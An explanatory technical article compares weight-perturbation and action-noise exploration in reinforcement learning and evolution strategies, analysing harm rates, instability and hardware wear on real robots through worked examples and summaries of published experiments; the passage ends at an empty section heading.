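# Weight perturbation and action noise as ways to explore safely on real systems

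## The two kinds of exploration noise and what counts as harm

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a score records how well it did, and a learning rule changes the controller so that high scores become more likely. A controller that always takes the action it currently rates best learns little about the alternatives, so it must sometimes try them. Engineers call this exploration, and the simplest way to produce it is to add random noise, either to the controller's actions or to the adjustable numbers that determine those actions. The choice mostly affects learning speed in a simulator, but on a real robot, an industrial plant or a service with live users, it also affects what can go wrong during a trial.

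A standard test machine is a pole hinged to a motorised cart on a short track. *Exploring Parameter Space in Reinforcement Learning* (Rückstieß, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) uses a simulated one that updates 50 times a second. Its state x_t at step t consists of four numbers: the pole's angle, how fast that angle is changing, and the cart's position and velocity. The action u_t is a single number, the force on the cart. The policy π_θ is the function that turns the state into the action. Here it is linear, meaning it multiplies each of the four state numbers by a weight and adds up the results, and θ is the list of weights. An episode is one attempt at the task, from reset to stop, and the horizon T is its number of steps, so a ten-second attempt has T = 500. The same terms apply to larger machines, such as the paper's simulated two-legged robot, which has 41 readings, 11 joint commands and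 a neural network of 1,111 weights.

### The two rules

With action noise, the controller computes its usual action and adds a random number to it:

u_t = π_θ(x_t) + η_t, with a fresh η_t at every step.

With a weight perturbation, the randomness enters before the episode starts:

u_t = π_(θ+ε)(x_t), with one ε for the whole episode.

Both kinds of noise are usually Gaussian with mean zero. The standard deviation of η_t is σ_a, in units of force for the cart, and the standard deviation of ε is σ_w for each weight. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) defines both rules formally, with action noise drawn independently at each step and weight noise drawn independently for each episode. A ten-second cart episode therefore involves 500 draws of one number under action noise, and one draw of four numbers under a weight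 perturbation. Schemes that redraw the noise every few steps lie in between.

For a linear policy, the second rule expands to (θ+ε)·x_t = θ·x_t + ε·x_t. The perturbation adds a force ε·x_t that depends on the state. This force is zero when the cart stands still at the centre with the pole upright, and it grows as the system moves away from that state. Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues (2017) point out in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* that a policy with perturbed weights takes the same action every time it meets the same state within an episode, whereas under action noise the action will almost certainly differ.

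*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that some policy in the learner's own family can reproduce any action that perturbed weights produce. Action noise does not guarantee this. In practice, if a perturbed policy drops the pole, the operator can save its four weights and run them again. A drop caused by action noise depends on both the policy and a particular sequence of random numbers, and perhaps no setting of the weights would have behaved that way.

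### One generation of an evolution strategy

Evolution strategies (ES) learn from weight perturbations alone. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) applied them to neural-network policies. Each pass through the training loop is called a generation and starts from the current weights θ, called the parent.

1. Draw N perturbations ε_1, …, ε_N, each with standard deviation σ_w per weight. The perturbed copies θ+ε_i are the offspring, and the Gaussian around the parent is the search distribution.
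2. Run each offspring for one episode.
3. Record a single score F_i for each episode.
4. Move the parent by an average of the perturbations, weighted by score: θ_new = θ + α/(N σ_w²) · Σ F_i ε_i, where α is a step size.

Some invented numbers show how the last step works. Suppose only the weight on the pole's angle varies, its value in the parent is 20, and σ_w = 2. Four offspring with perturbations +1, −1, +3 and −3 keep the pole up for 8, 6, 10 and 4 seconds, where a full episode lasts 10 seconds. The weighted sum is 8 − 6 + 30 − 12 = 20, dividing by N σ_w² = 16 gives 1.25, and with α = 0.8 the weight moves from 20 to 21. The pole fell in three of the four trials, and the update used those three as much as the successful one. An ES learns from differences between scores, so it learns nothing from a population whose members all do equally well.

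The perturbations in the example come in pairs of opposite sign. Salimans and colleagues also use such pairs because they reduce the variance of the estimate. They also replace the raw scores with ranks so that one extreme result cannot dominate an update. This is a drawback on hardware, because an offspring that wrecks the machine gets the same weight as one that merely comes last.

The basic evolution strategies (ES) loop runs only perturbed copies of the parent policy, so an operator who wants to know how the parent itself behaves has to run extra episodes. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes a safety-aware ES that does this. In each iteration, it first runs the unperturbed policy on a fixed set of scenarios and identifies the worst ones by reward and constraint violations. It then scores the candidates on both measures, and afterwards checks the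 resulting policy statistically.

Weight noise by itself does not make a method an ES. Plappert and colleagues perturb the weights at the start of an episode, as an ES does, but their off-policy variants record every step and train the unperturbed network on those records by ordinary gradient methods. An ES learns only from the episode's total reward. In their comparison on 21 Atari games, the gradient-based learner with weight noise beat the published ES results on 15, after 40 million frames of play against 1,000 million. The comparison dates from 2017 and concerns video games, so the 25-fold difference in frames should not be assumed to hold for a robot. Salimans and colleagues show, however, that the variance of a simple gradient estimate from action noise grows nearly in proportion to the episode length T, while the corresponding term for ES does not depend on T. This favours ES when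 episodes are long and actions have lasting effects.

While an episode is running, both methods follow the same equation, so a safety analysis of one perturbed episode applies to both. The methods differ in how many such episodes the learner needs and in how the parent changes afterwards.

### What counts as harm

An operator needs a definition of harm that can be checked against a log. The usual approach is to forbid certain states and actions before training starts, and to count each entry into a forbidden state or use of a forbidden action as a constraint violation. For the cart, these violations might be hitting the end of the track, letting the pole tilt past some limit, and applying a force above the motor's rating. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) uses a narrower definition based on error states, which end the episode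 with damage to the learner or to something else. The risk of a state under a given policy is then the probability that a run from that state ends in an error state. The broader definition also covers violations that don't end the episode, so one episode can contain many.

Neither version refers to intentions, and harm doesn't require them. The ES loop draws Gaussian numbers and averages them. It has no representation of the end of the track, but it will drive the cart into it if the draw points that way. A penalty in the score helps only after a collision. García and Fernández observe that, without prior knowledge, random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before the learner can label it as undesirable. In their example, a learner that sometimes picks random actions may repeatedly crash a hovering helicopter.

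How much harm a scheme does depends on what one counts. Let v be the expected fraction of steps in violation, and let p be the harm rate, the probability that an episode contains at least one violation. The two are related by

v ≤ p ≤ vT.

The left side holds because an episode cannot contain more than T violations. The right side holds because the chance of at least one unsafe state is no greater than the expected number of them, an inequality given in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). With T = 500, the upper bound is 500 times the lower one, so two carts with the same v of 0.001 can have very different harm rates. A cart that touches the end of the track for a single step in half of its episodes has a harm rate of 0.5. A cart that has no violations in 999 episodes out of 1,000 and spends the whole of the remaining one in violation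 has a harm rate of 0.001.

The first cart is worse if any contact breaks the sensor, but the second is worse if only sustained contact does damage, by burning out the motor. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) similarly criticize limits on average cost for treating rare severe events like frequent mild ones, and they propose a measure based on consecutive unsafe steps. The harm rate counts a scratch and a fire equally, so where severity varies a lot, it makes sense to keep a separate list of forbidden states and a separate harm rate for each grade of damage.

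A generation runs many episodes, so it is more likely to cause harm than a single episode. If each of the N offspring runs one episode with harm rate p, and the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one harmful episode is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For N = 100, this chance is about 0.095 at a harm rate of 0.001 and about 0.63 at a harm rate of 0.01. Opposite-sign pairs are not independent, and neither are successive trials on a machine that wears out, but the chance is still at most the sum of the episodes' harm rates. Over fifty generations of 100 episodes, a harm rate of 0.001 gives five harmful episodes on average.

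For an ES, p is also an average over the search distribution. A value of 0.01 can mean that every offspring has a 1% chance of failing in each episode, or that 1% of offspring fail every time. The generation carries the same risk in both cases, but rerunning an offspring that has survived once carries a 1% risk in the first case and none in the second.

### Harm from trials and harm from updates

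Offspring can do harm while the learner gathers data, but the update can also cause harm. Because scores are noisy and N is finite, the weighted average can move the parent to worse weights. The effect lasts longer than that of a bad offspring, which is discarded after one episode, because the new parent becomes the centre of the next search distribution and may end up as the policy that the operator deploys.

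Rerunning the learned policy with the noise switched off is one way to separate harm caused by exploration from harm caused by the policy itself. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a study of legged robots learning to walk under constraints, attributes violations during training to exploration because reruns without exploration showed none. The method is sound, but a few reruns without violations put only a loose upper limit on the policy's harm rate without noise. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the number of violations during training separately from a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of safety, since the bound alone would not show how many there were.

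Guarantees about policy updates can also cover the trials, depending on where the noise is added. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) study constraints such as staying inside a safe set for the whole episode with at least a prescribed probability. They prove that, from a safe start and under their assumptions, every policy in a series of updates stays within a margin of the constraint with high probability. The margin shrinks as the number of trial episodes per update grows, down to a level set by the bias of the estimates. The constraint applies to the same randomised policy that gathers the data, so the guarantee covers the trials as well. The same guarantee for an ES parent would cover no trials, because the loop runs only offspring. To cover them, the constraint has to apply to the search distribution. Little work had done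 this by 2025, when Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, described the state of the art in policy-based constrained learning as confined to action noise and offered an algorithm that handles both kinds of noise.

A simulator removes trial harm because nothing in it is at stake and a reset restores everything. Salimans and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes on 1,440 parallel workers, and its falls used up only computing time. Resetting a physical robot does not repair the damage from a fall. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, lists costly and irreversible trials among the main differences between physical and digital learning. It describes action filters and human takeover as safeguards during trials, and a separate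 verification step that rejects unsafe updates. Restoring a live service's earlier weights likewise does not undo any harm to customers already served by the newer ones.

Some methods therefore divide exploration between a learned model and the real system. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the learner tries potentially unsafe behaviour only in the model, and on the real system it hands control to a conservative policy when necessary to stay within a safety budget. Update harm is still possible because the model never matches the real system exactly, so a policy that looked safe in simulation can fail on its first real episode.

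## Working out what one perturbed episode can do

A pure integrator is the simplest system for comparing the two kinds of noise. It adds each action u to its state x, so the next state is x′ = x + u. A cart whose controller commands its velocity behaves this way. Suppose the parent policy holds the cart still, and exploration adds a disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the action at each of 100 steps.

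If the disturbances at each step are independent, their variances add. After T steps the cart's position has a standard deviation of 0.01·√T, which is 0.1 for T = 100. If the controller instead draws one offset at the start and keeps it, the displacement is T times the offset, so its standard deviation after 100 steps is 1.0. This is larger than with independent noise by a factor of √T, which reaches 100 over 10,000 steps. With a wall 0.5 away on either side, the cart hits a wall in about one 100-step episode in a million with independent noise, and in 62% of episodes with a held offset.

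A weight perturbation produces a held offset of this kind when it changes the policy's bias, the constant that the policy adds to its action in every state. Noise redrawn every n steps falls between a held offset and noise redrawn at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01·√(nT), or about 0.32 for n = 10. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, use this scheme and treat n as a setting to tune.

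The drift from independent noise also depends on the control rate. If the same controller runs 100 times as often over the same period, with the same velocity noise, each step moves the cart less and this drift falls tenfold. The drift from a held offset doesn't change. Raffin and colleagues count the cancelling of successive perturbations among the drawbacks of independent noise on real robots, because it limits how much of the state space the learner sees, but that limit also protects the machine.

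Some tasks cannot be learned without drift. In *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022) trained controllers for a simulated car that must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Training failed with independent Gaussian noise but succeeded with Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, in which each value stays close to the last. With their settings, each noise value keeps 99.85% of the one before, so over 100 steps the noise behaves much like a slowly changing offset. But in most of their other tasks, covering more of the state space was associated with worse performance. On the simulated cart and pole, Rückstieß and colleagues found that an action-noise learner improved as they redrew the noise less often, down to about once every four steps. Redrawing it once every eight steps gave almost no further gain.

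*Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) and related work use a single exponent to describe the range between the extremes. The 2023 paper shows that a lower exponent makes a random walk change direction more often and stay more local. Eberhard's *Pink Noise Is All You Need* recommends pink noise, an intermediate setting, as a default for learning. It illustrates the choice with an integrator whose state cannot leave a box, but on a real system the edge of the box may be a wall that the system can hit.

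### A feedback loop that one weight can destabilise

Most controllers correct the state when it drifts, which changes the comparison. For example, the system x′ = 1.1x + u moves 10% further from zero at every step when u = 0. The parent policy applies u = −0.6x, so the closed loop is x′ = 0.5x and any displacement halves at each step.

With action noise of σ_a = 0.2 added, each step halves x, which divides its variance by four, and then adds a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. The variance V settles where V = 0.25V + 0.04, which gives V ≈ 0.053 and a standard deviation of about 0.23.

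A weight perturbation with σ_w = 0.2 changes the gain from −0.6 to −0.6 + ε. At |x| = 1 this alters the action by the same typical amount as the action noise. The closed loop, however, becomes

x′ = (0.5 + ε)x,

and it is unstable if the factor in brackets is larger than 1 in size. That happens when ε exceeds 0.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations, and the probability is about 0.6%. (A factor below −1 would also be unstable, but it would take a draw 7.5 standard deviations out.) Among 100 offspring, the chance of at least one runaway is about 46%.

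An offspring with ε = 0.6 has a gain of exactly zero, so the perturbation has in effect switched the controller off, and x grows by a factor of 1.1 per step. Over 50 steps this multiplies x by 117, so a displacement of 0.01, which an operator might not notice, becomes 1.17. If the actuator cannot push harder than 1, the system's own growth equals the largest possible correction at |x| = 10. Beyond that, restoring the parent's weights can no longer bring x back.

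The same difficulty appears in the theory of learning linear controllers. *Derivative-Free Methods for Policy Optimization* (Malik, Pananjady and colleagues, 2018) proves that a search using only the scores of trial runs can find near-optimal feedback gains. The proof has to keep the search inside the region where the system is stable, which restricts the algorithm's settings. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022) adds that each perturbed controller must stay in that region, as well as the current one. In the example, the unperturbed controller is comfortably stable, but some of its perturbed versions are not. General bounds on perturbed feedback loops give the same margin of 0.5 here.

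Persistence alone does not explain the runaway. Persistent noise added to the action is fairly harmless in this loop. A constant offset b moves the resting point to 2b, so an offset with a standard deviation of 0.2 spreads x by 0.40. *Pink Noise LQR* has a matching general result that, for a given linear policy, the correlation of the noise over time leaves the expected trajectory unchanged but alters the expected cost. Redrawing the weight perturbation at every step is also harmless, because the average of x² is then multiplied by 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 per step.

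| Noise with standard deviation 0.2 | Redrawn at every step | Held for the whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the action | x settles to a spread of 0.23 | x settles to a spread of 0.40 |
| Added to the weight | x shrinks to zero | x shrinks to zero in 99.4% of episodes and runs away in 0.6% |

A runaway therefore needs a perturbation that both multiplies the state and lasts. If the weights were redrawn every eight steps, the state of the offspring with a factor of 1.1 would grow only 2.1-fold before the next draw, which would most likely be stable. But each episode's score would then reflect more than one set of weights, and the evolution strategy's update needs a score that belongs to a single set.

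### Why the perturbation matters most far from zero

The weight perturbation changes the action by εx, which, as on the cart, is zero when x is zero. The change is typically 0.02 at x = 0.1 and 2 at x = 10. For a linear policy with several inputs, Rückstieß and colleagues give the variance of the action as the sum of the squared state values, each multiplied by the variance of its weight. A perturbation that has little effect near the normal operating point can therefore change the action drastically in an emergency, when the state is far from that point.

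The effect of a perturbation depends on its size relative to the parent's correction, which is 0.6|x|. Under action noise, the correction is weaker than the noise near zero but outweighs it as the state moves out, and is three times as large at |x| = 1 and thirty times as large at |x| = 10. Under a weight perturbation, the ratio of perturbation to correction is |ε|/0.6 everywhere, so an offspring whose correction is too weak to hold the state at 0.1 also can't hold it at 10.

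If an episode starts at exactly x = 0 and nothing disturbs the system, an unstable offspring stays still and gets a top score. The operator learns about the offspring's stability only by starting from the kind of displacement that the system will meet in use. This applies less strictly to neural networks, because they have biases and their internal signals are seldom all zero at the operating point. Raffin and colleagues regard the dependence on the size of the state as a limitation and generate exploration noise from the network's last hidden layer instead of the state, so the size of the noise depends on the network's design.

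Short episodes can also hide instability. Suppose each episode starts at x = 0.1, the operator forbids |x| > 1, and the exploration noise is the only disturbance. The harm rates are then roughly as follows.

| Steps per episode | Harm rate with action noise, σ_a = 0.2 | Harm rate with weight perturbation, σ_w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 0.31% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.58% |
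| 5,000 | 7% | 0.62% |

Within 50 steps, only an offspring with a factor above about 1.047 can grow from 0.1 to 1. With more time, slower-growing unstable offspring also reach 1, and the harm rate levels off at 0.6%, the share of offspring that are unstable. With action noise, the risk keeps accumulating. The limit lies 4.3 standard deviations out, so the risk per step is only about 1.5 in 100,000, but by 500 steps the total risk exceeds that of the weight perturbation.

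So by harm rate alone, the "stable" choice is worse in long episodes. But the violations differ greatly in size and duration. Under action noise, x typically passes the limit by about 0.05, and the next step brings it back to around 0.5. For the offspring with a factor of 1.1, x reaches 11.7 after 50 steps and is still accelerating.

All the runaways come from one tail of the Gaussian, so cutting off that tail removes them. In *Harnessing Bounded-Support Evolution Strategies for Policy Refinement*, Hirschowitz and Ramos (2025) draw each weight's perturbation from a triangular distribution, which peaks at zero and has a hard limit on both sides. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the distribution extends to 0.49, just inside the example's margin of 0.5. The harm rate from instability would therefore fall from 0.6% to zero without any reduction in σ_w. This result depends on knowing the margin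 and having a single weight. In a network with thousands of weights, many small changes can combine, so we can infer little about their joint effect from the limit on each one.

Hirschowitz and Ramos tested the method on simulated robot arms, starting from competent policies. They report that the update estimates varied 83% less than with Gaussian perturbations at the same scale setting. But at that setting, their triangular distribution has a sixth of the Gaussian's variance. Smaller perturbations could account for most of the difference, so the figure is weak evidence that the cut-off itself helps.

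### How close the edge is in neural policies

A scalar example can be built to have an edge anywhere, but in simulation many trained networks also have one nearby. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) took a trained policy for a simulated humanoid, varied a single weight and plotted performance over 1,000-step episodes. The curve was jagged and had jumps, partly because a fall ends the episode. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) examined policies that learn by imitating an expert. From one training update to the next, the reward swung by more than half of its maximum, while the error in imitating the expert's actions moved by less than 1% of its range. The small change in error is the more worrying result for an operator, because the average action error can look steady while the behaviour of the closed loop changes completely.

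Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, likewise found that popular algorithms pass through regions where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that performance as a function of the weights can be fractal, with no direction of steady improvement. Where this is the case, testing one perturbation gives poor evidence about nearby ones.

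These results mostly concern policies trained with gradient methods, but evolution strategies (ES) tend to find policies that tolerate larger perturbations. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, perturbed trained policies in random directions and measured how large the perturbation had to be, relative to the weights, before half of the perturbed copies stopped solving the task. In every setting they compared, this radius was larger for ES than for PPO, a standard gradient method based on action noise. This is probably because an ES scores perturbed copies of a parent policy, so it favours parents whose copies also do well. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) describes the same preference and notes that it grows with the size of the perturbation.

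This is good news for ES, but a radius at which half of the copies fail is far too coarse for a safety case. In the scalar example, half of all perturbations of a fixed size fail once that size reaches 0.5, yet Gaussian perturbations with σ_w = 0.2 already give a 46% chance of a runaway per generation. The measure is also based on returns in simulation, and a policy can solve its task while violating constraints.

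### A path beside a drop

Weight perturbation can also be much safer than action noise. Suppose a robot has to walk 1,000 steps along a path beside a drop. At every step, its controller brings it back to the middle of the path, and action noise then pushes it sideways by an independent random amount. If the edge is 3.09 standard deviations from the middle, the robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step. Its chance of surviving all 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so it falls in about 63% of episodes.

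When the randomness is in the weights, one perturbation shifts the robot's whole line of travel sideways, with the same standard deviation, and the robot keeps to the shifted line. It falls only if that one shift passes the edge, which happens in 0.1% of episodes. The few offspring that fall will do so on every run, and the rest are as safe at step 1,000 as at step 1. Rückstieß and colleagues show the difference in plots of several trials, where action noise produces many ragged copies of one trajectory and parameter noise produces smooth trajectories that differ from each other.

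Cutting σ_a by 35% is enough to bring the harm rate of action noise down from 63% to 0.1% over the whole walk. At that rate, the risk per step has to be about one in a million, which means the edge must be 4.75 standard deviations away. An operator who can accept slower learning may therefore not need to change the type of noise. On a longer path, σ_a would have to be cut somewhat more, while the weight perturbation would need no adjustment.

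The example also assumes that the perturbation only shifts the line. A perturbation that weakens the robot's tendency to return to the line causes the same runaway as in the feedback example, this time next to a drop. Real policies have some weights that shift the line and others that affect the return to it, so an offspring can fail in either way.

An ES will eventually move the parent away from the edge, but it needs some falls first. With a harm rate of 0.1% and 100 offspring per generation, about nine generations in ten contain no fall, and those generations don't push the parent away from the edge unless the score rewards distance from it.

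### Spread-out and concentrated failures

In the drop example, both kinds of noise put the robot beyond the edge with the same probability at any given step. The only difference is that action noise spreads the failures thinly over almost all episodes, while the weight perturbation concentrates them in a few. If v is the fraction of steps in violation and p is the harm rate, the earlier bounds v ≤ p ≤ vT allow p to be anything from 0.1% to 100%. The weight perturbation gives a harm rate at the bottom of that range, and action noise gives one well towards the top.

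When a loss is irreversible, it is better for failures to be concentrated in a few episodes. A robot that has gone over the edge cannot fall again, so only the number of episodes with at least one failure matters. Over 1,000 walks, we would expect action noise to destroy 632 robots and the weight perturbation to destroy one.

Action noise becomes the better choice when contact causes only repairable wear. If a rubber bumper replaces the drop, the robot can touch it without ending the episode. Over 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, both schemes produce about 1,000 steps of contact. Action noise spreads these out at about one per episode, and a technician can replace the bumper when it wears thin. Weight perturbation puts them all in one episode, in which the robot leans on the bumper for 1,000 steps in a row and may burn out its motor. Spread-out failures are acceptable only if each one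 is minor, however, and jerky motion can itself be harmful. Raffin and colleagues stopped a trial of independent noise because it was damaging a robot's tendons.

This rule of thumb compares schemes with equal v, but in practice v will differ. The feedback example shows the worst combination, where weight perturbation makes failures both concentrated and far more severe. Only 0.6% of offspring run away, but a generation of 100 would still have 0.6 runaways on average, which is a serious risk if a single one would destroy the machine.

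The total risk also depends on how many episodes the learner needs. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (2019) concludes that the number of trials needed to learn grows with the horizon for action noise and with the number of weights for weight perturbation. With action noise, a long horizon therefore raises both the risk of each episode and the number of episodes. With weight perturbation, a large network raises the number of episodes. For either method, a harm rate of 0.1% per episode is too high for a machine that nobody can replace, because it makes at least one loss about 99% likely over 5,000 episodes.

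### Policies with memory

So far the action has depended only on the current state. Many controllers also carry something over from earlier steps, such as a running total of past errors or the internal signals of a recurrent network. Rückstieß and colleagues trained recurrent networks in two of their simulated tasks, standing and grasping. Plappert and colleagues note that a perturbed policy without memory gives one action per state. This no longer holds for a policy with memory, because the robot can return to the same state with a different memory and act differently. The action is repeatable only if both the state and the memory are the same.

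A perturbation can now do something at x = 0, because the memory need not be zero there. It can also destabilise the loop through the memory. Add to the earlier controller a running total h of past states, which engineers use to remove a steady error:

u = −0.6x − kh, with h′ = h + x and k = 0.05.

The loop is still stable, and action noise with σ_a = 0.2 spreads x by 0.24, hardly more than before. But stability now requires k to lie between 0 and 0.5. If k becomes even slightly negative, the controller adds to an accumulated error instead of removing it. Perturbing k alone with σ_w = 0.2 makes about 41% of offspring unstable. The same perturbation of the other gain makes about 1.2% unstable, up from 0.6% without the running total. The parent looks equally steady in both cases, so you can't tell from its behaviour that one of its weights is much more sensitive.

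Memory also weakens the protection that redrawing noise provides. If the policy remembers its executed actions, one random push can influence many later actions, so even independent noise can persist somewhat like a held offset. The operator has to reset the memory along with the machine between episodes. Otherwise an offspring starts with its predecessor's memory and may fail, or appear to fail, because of it.

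## Choosing where to add the noise on a physical machine

Noise can break hardware even without pushing the system past its limits. Raffin and colleagues gave up on independent action noise on an elastic humanoid neck that four tendons pull into position. Thirty times a second, the policy changed the force in each tendon by up to 5 newtons, and the software kept the forces between 10 and 40 newtons. The noise made the commands jump around within those ranges, and friction on the bearings would have broken the tendons if the run had continued.

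Every force would have passed a check against its limits. Where jitter can cause damage, the list of forbidden actions also needs a limit on how much the action may change from one step to the next.

### A setting between the two noises

The team then trained the neck with a scheme that lies between the two kinds of noise. State-dependent exploration, which dates from 2008, leaves the policy's weights alone and adds a random function of the state to its output:

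u_t = π_θ(x_t) + E·x_t.

Here E is a table of random numbers, with one row per action and one column per state reading. The learner draws it once at the start of the episode. If the policy is linear, the rule becomes u_t = (θ + E)·x_t, which is exactly a weight perturbation.

The generalised version, gSDE, replaces x_t with the outputs z_t of the policy network's last hidden layer and redraws E every n steps. The network's final layer is linear and multiplies z_t by a weight matrix W, so the noisy output is (W + E)·z_t. gSDE therefore perturbs only the last layer's weights, and each perturbation lasts n steps.

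The interval n sets how many steps each noise draw lasts. At n = 1 the noise is fresh at every step, although its size still depends on z_t. When n equals the episode length, one draw lasts for the whole episode. At the neck's 30 steps a second, n = 8 is about a quarter of a second and n = 64 is just over two seconds. An unstable draw can affect the machine only for that long before it is replaced. In the earlier feedback loop, the bad draw that roughly doubled the state in 8 steps would multiply it by about 446 in 64. An operator should therefore compare n with how quickly the machine can get out of control, as well as with how well it learns.

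The size of the noise also needs monitoring, because it can change during training. E enters linearly, so the action has a known Gaussian distribution and the learner can adjust the spread of E by gradient steps. The learner takes these steps to raise the score, so a spread that was safe early in training may become unsafe later.

### A neck, a quadruped and a model car

On the neck, Raffin and colleagues trained two controllers for two hours each with soft actor-critic (SAC), a learner that stores every step and reuses it many times. One run used gSDE, and the other used a filter that removed changes faster than about two per second from the actions. They compared both with a controller that engineers had already built from a model of the neck.

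| Controller | Position error | Orientation error | Average jitter per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with gSDE | 2.65 mm | 2.85° | 0.20° |
| SAC with filtered actions | 1.98 mm | 3.53° | 0.38° |
| Model-based | 1.32 mm | 2.90° | 0.16° |

The differences in accuracy are small compared with the spread of the measurements. The clearest difference is that the filtered run produced a controller with almost twice the jitter. But the filtered run finished, so an operator who already has a working action-noise learner can try a filter before replacing the learner. Neither learned controller beat the model-based one, which needed no exploration on the robot.

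The second robot was an elastic quadruped that learned to walk in about 8 hours of interaction, spread over several days. External cameras or sensors tracked it, and each episode ended after five seconds, or earlier if the robot fell or left the permitted area. A treadmill made it easier to return the robot to its starting position. The third robot was a model car that learned to drive round a track from camera images in less than 30 minutes. A safety driver took over when the car was about to crash or had crashed, which ended the episode. Each takeover also reduced the car's reward, which included a bonus for driving without one.

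Eight hours of five-second episodes is at least 5,760 episodes. The number of falls and driver interventions wasn't reported, so we can't calculate a harm rate for either machine. Both machines survived training under human supervision, on tasks where a fall or crash was tolerable. None of the three robots was trained with ordinary weight noise or with an evolution strategy (ES).

### What a smoothness score leaves out

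Raffin and colleagues compared gSDE with weight noise in simulation. To measure jitter, they divided the change in action between successive steps by the largest possible change, squared the result, and multiplied the average by 100. This "continuity cost" is 0 for a constant action and 100 for an action that jumps from one limit to the other at every step. These are the results for two of their four walking tasks, the four-legged "Ant" and the one-legged "Hopper", after a million steps of SAC. The return is the total reward per episode, and the continuity cost was measured during training.

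| Exploration noise | Ant: return | Ant: continuity cost | Hopper: return | Hopper: continuity cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2600 | 2.0 | 1661 | 1.8 |
| Independent action noise | 3394 | 5.1 | 2434 | 3.6 |
| Weight noise | 3294 | 2.1 | 1685 | 2.2 |
| gSDE, redrawn every 8 steps | 3459 | 3.9 | 2646 | 2.4 |
| gSDE, held for the episode | 3044 | 2.6 | 2503 | 1.8 |

Weight noise looks like a good choice on Ant, where it cut the continuity cost by more than half, almost to the level without noise, and the loss in return is within the uncertainty of ten runs. On Hopper, the policy learned hardly better with weight noise than with no noise. Holding the noise fixed for a whole episode can't fully explain this, because episodic gSDE does that too and reached a return of 2503. The two methods differ in which layers they perturb and how they set the noise size, and either difference could be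 responsible.

The continuity cost measures wear, not constraint violations. A policy that pushes a cart into the end of the track with constant full force has a continuity cost of zero, and the runaways in the earlier feedback example were also smooth. The table therefore supports the claim that weight noise is easier on tendons, motors and gears, but it doesn't show how often the simulated robots fell.

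### The same noises on a pendulum and an arm

Hensel's (2019) bachelor's thesis from Darmstadt, *Correlated Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, comes closer to a direct comparison on hardware. He compared independent action noise, Ornstein-Uhlenbeck action noise (which changes slowly) and weight noise to find which would be best for refining simulation-trained controllers on a real machine. To make the comparison fair, he plotted each against the average change it caused in the actions.

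In a simulated pendulum task, independent action noise made the usual swing-up less precise but never produced a different kind of behaviour, even at the largest setting. Under weight noise, most perturbed policies still swung the pendulum up and balanced it, but some output the same action constantly and spun the pendulum at full speed. As in the drop example, the failures were concentrated in some of the policies, this time with a trained neural network. Hensel points out one bias in favour of action noise, because the controller was trained with independent action noise and could learn to correct for it.

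The real machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pendulum swings from its end. The controller scored 5.4 in simulation but only about 2.5 on the real pendulum at 100 steps a second, a rate that Hensel chose to leave room for improvement. Either kind of action noise soon brought the score close to zero. Weight noise raised the score at first, though the results varied widely, because some perturbations helped the pendulum to swing up and others did nothing. Hensel then went back to the simulator with a weaker controller that also scored 2.5. There the effects reversed, with action noise raising the score and weight noise lowering it.

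Choosing a noise for a real pendulum from either result would be unwise. Hensel calls the comparison inconclusive and says that it doesn't carry over well from simulation to the real system. He also didn't train any policies with the noises on the real pendulum, and instead of counting violations, he assumed that the score would penalise unsafe behaviour. The reversal is still useful to know about because most people would make this choice in a simulator.

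His last machine was a seven-jointed KUKA industrial arm that received 500 commands a second and had to hit a drum repeatedly. An expert set the maximum noise by watching how jerky the arm looked. Below that limit, independent noise barely moved the arm from its noise-free path because successive pushes cancelled out. Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which changes slowly, moved it visibly and made the joint torques about as jerky. The slowly changing noise therefore gave more exploration for the same wear, but it also took the arm further from a path someone had already checked.

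Hensel didn't run weight noise on the arm because its controller replayed a recorded movement, which gave no easy way to add comparable weight noise. He adds that it would probably have been too risky anyway, because weight noise tends to change a policy's behaviour completely. This judgement is based on the pendulum experiments, but it is reasonable for a heavy arm controlled by a neural network.

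### Robots that learned by changing a few parameters

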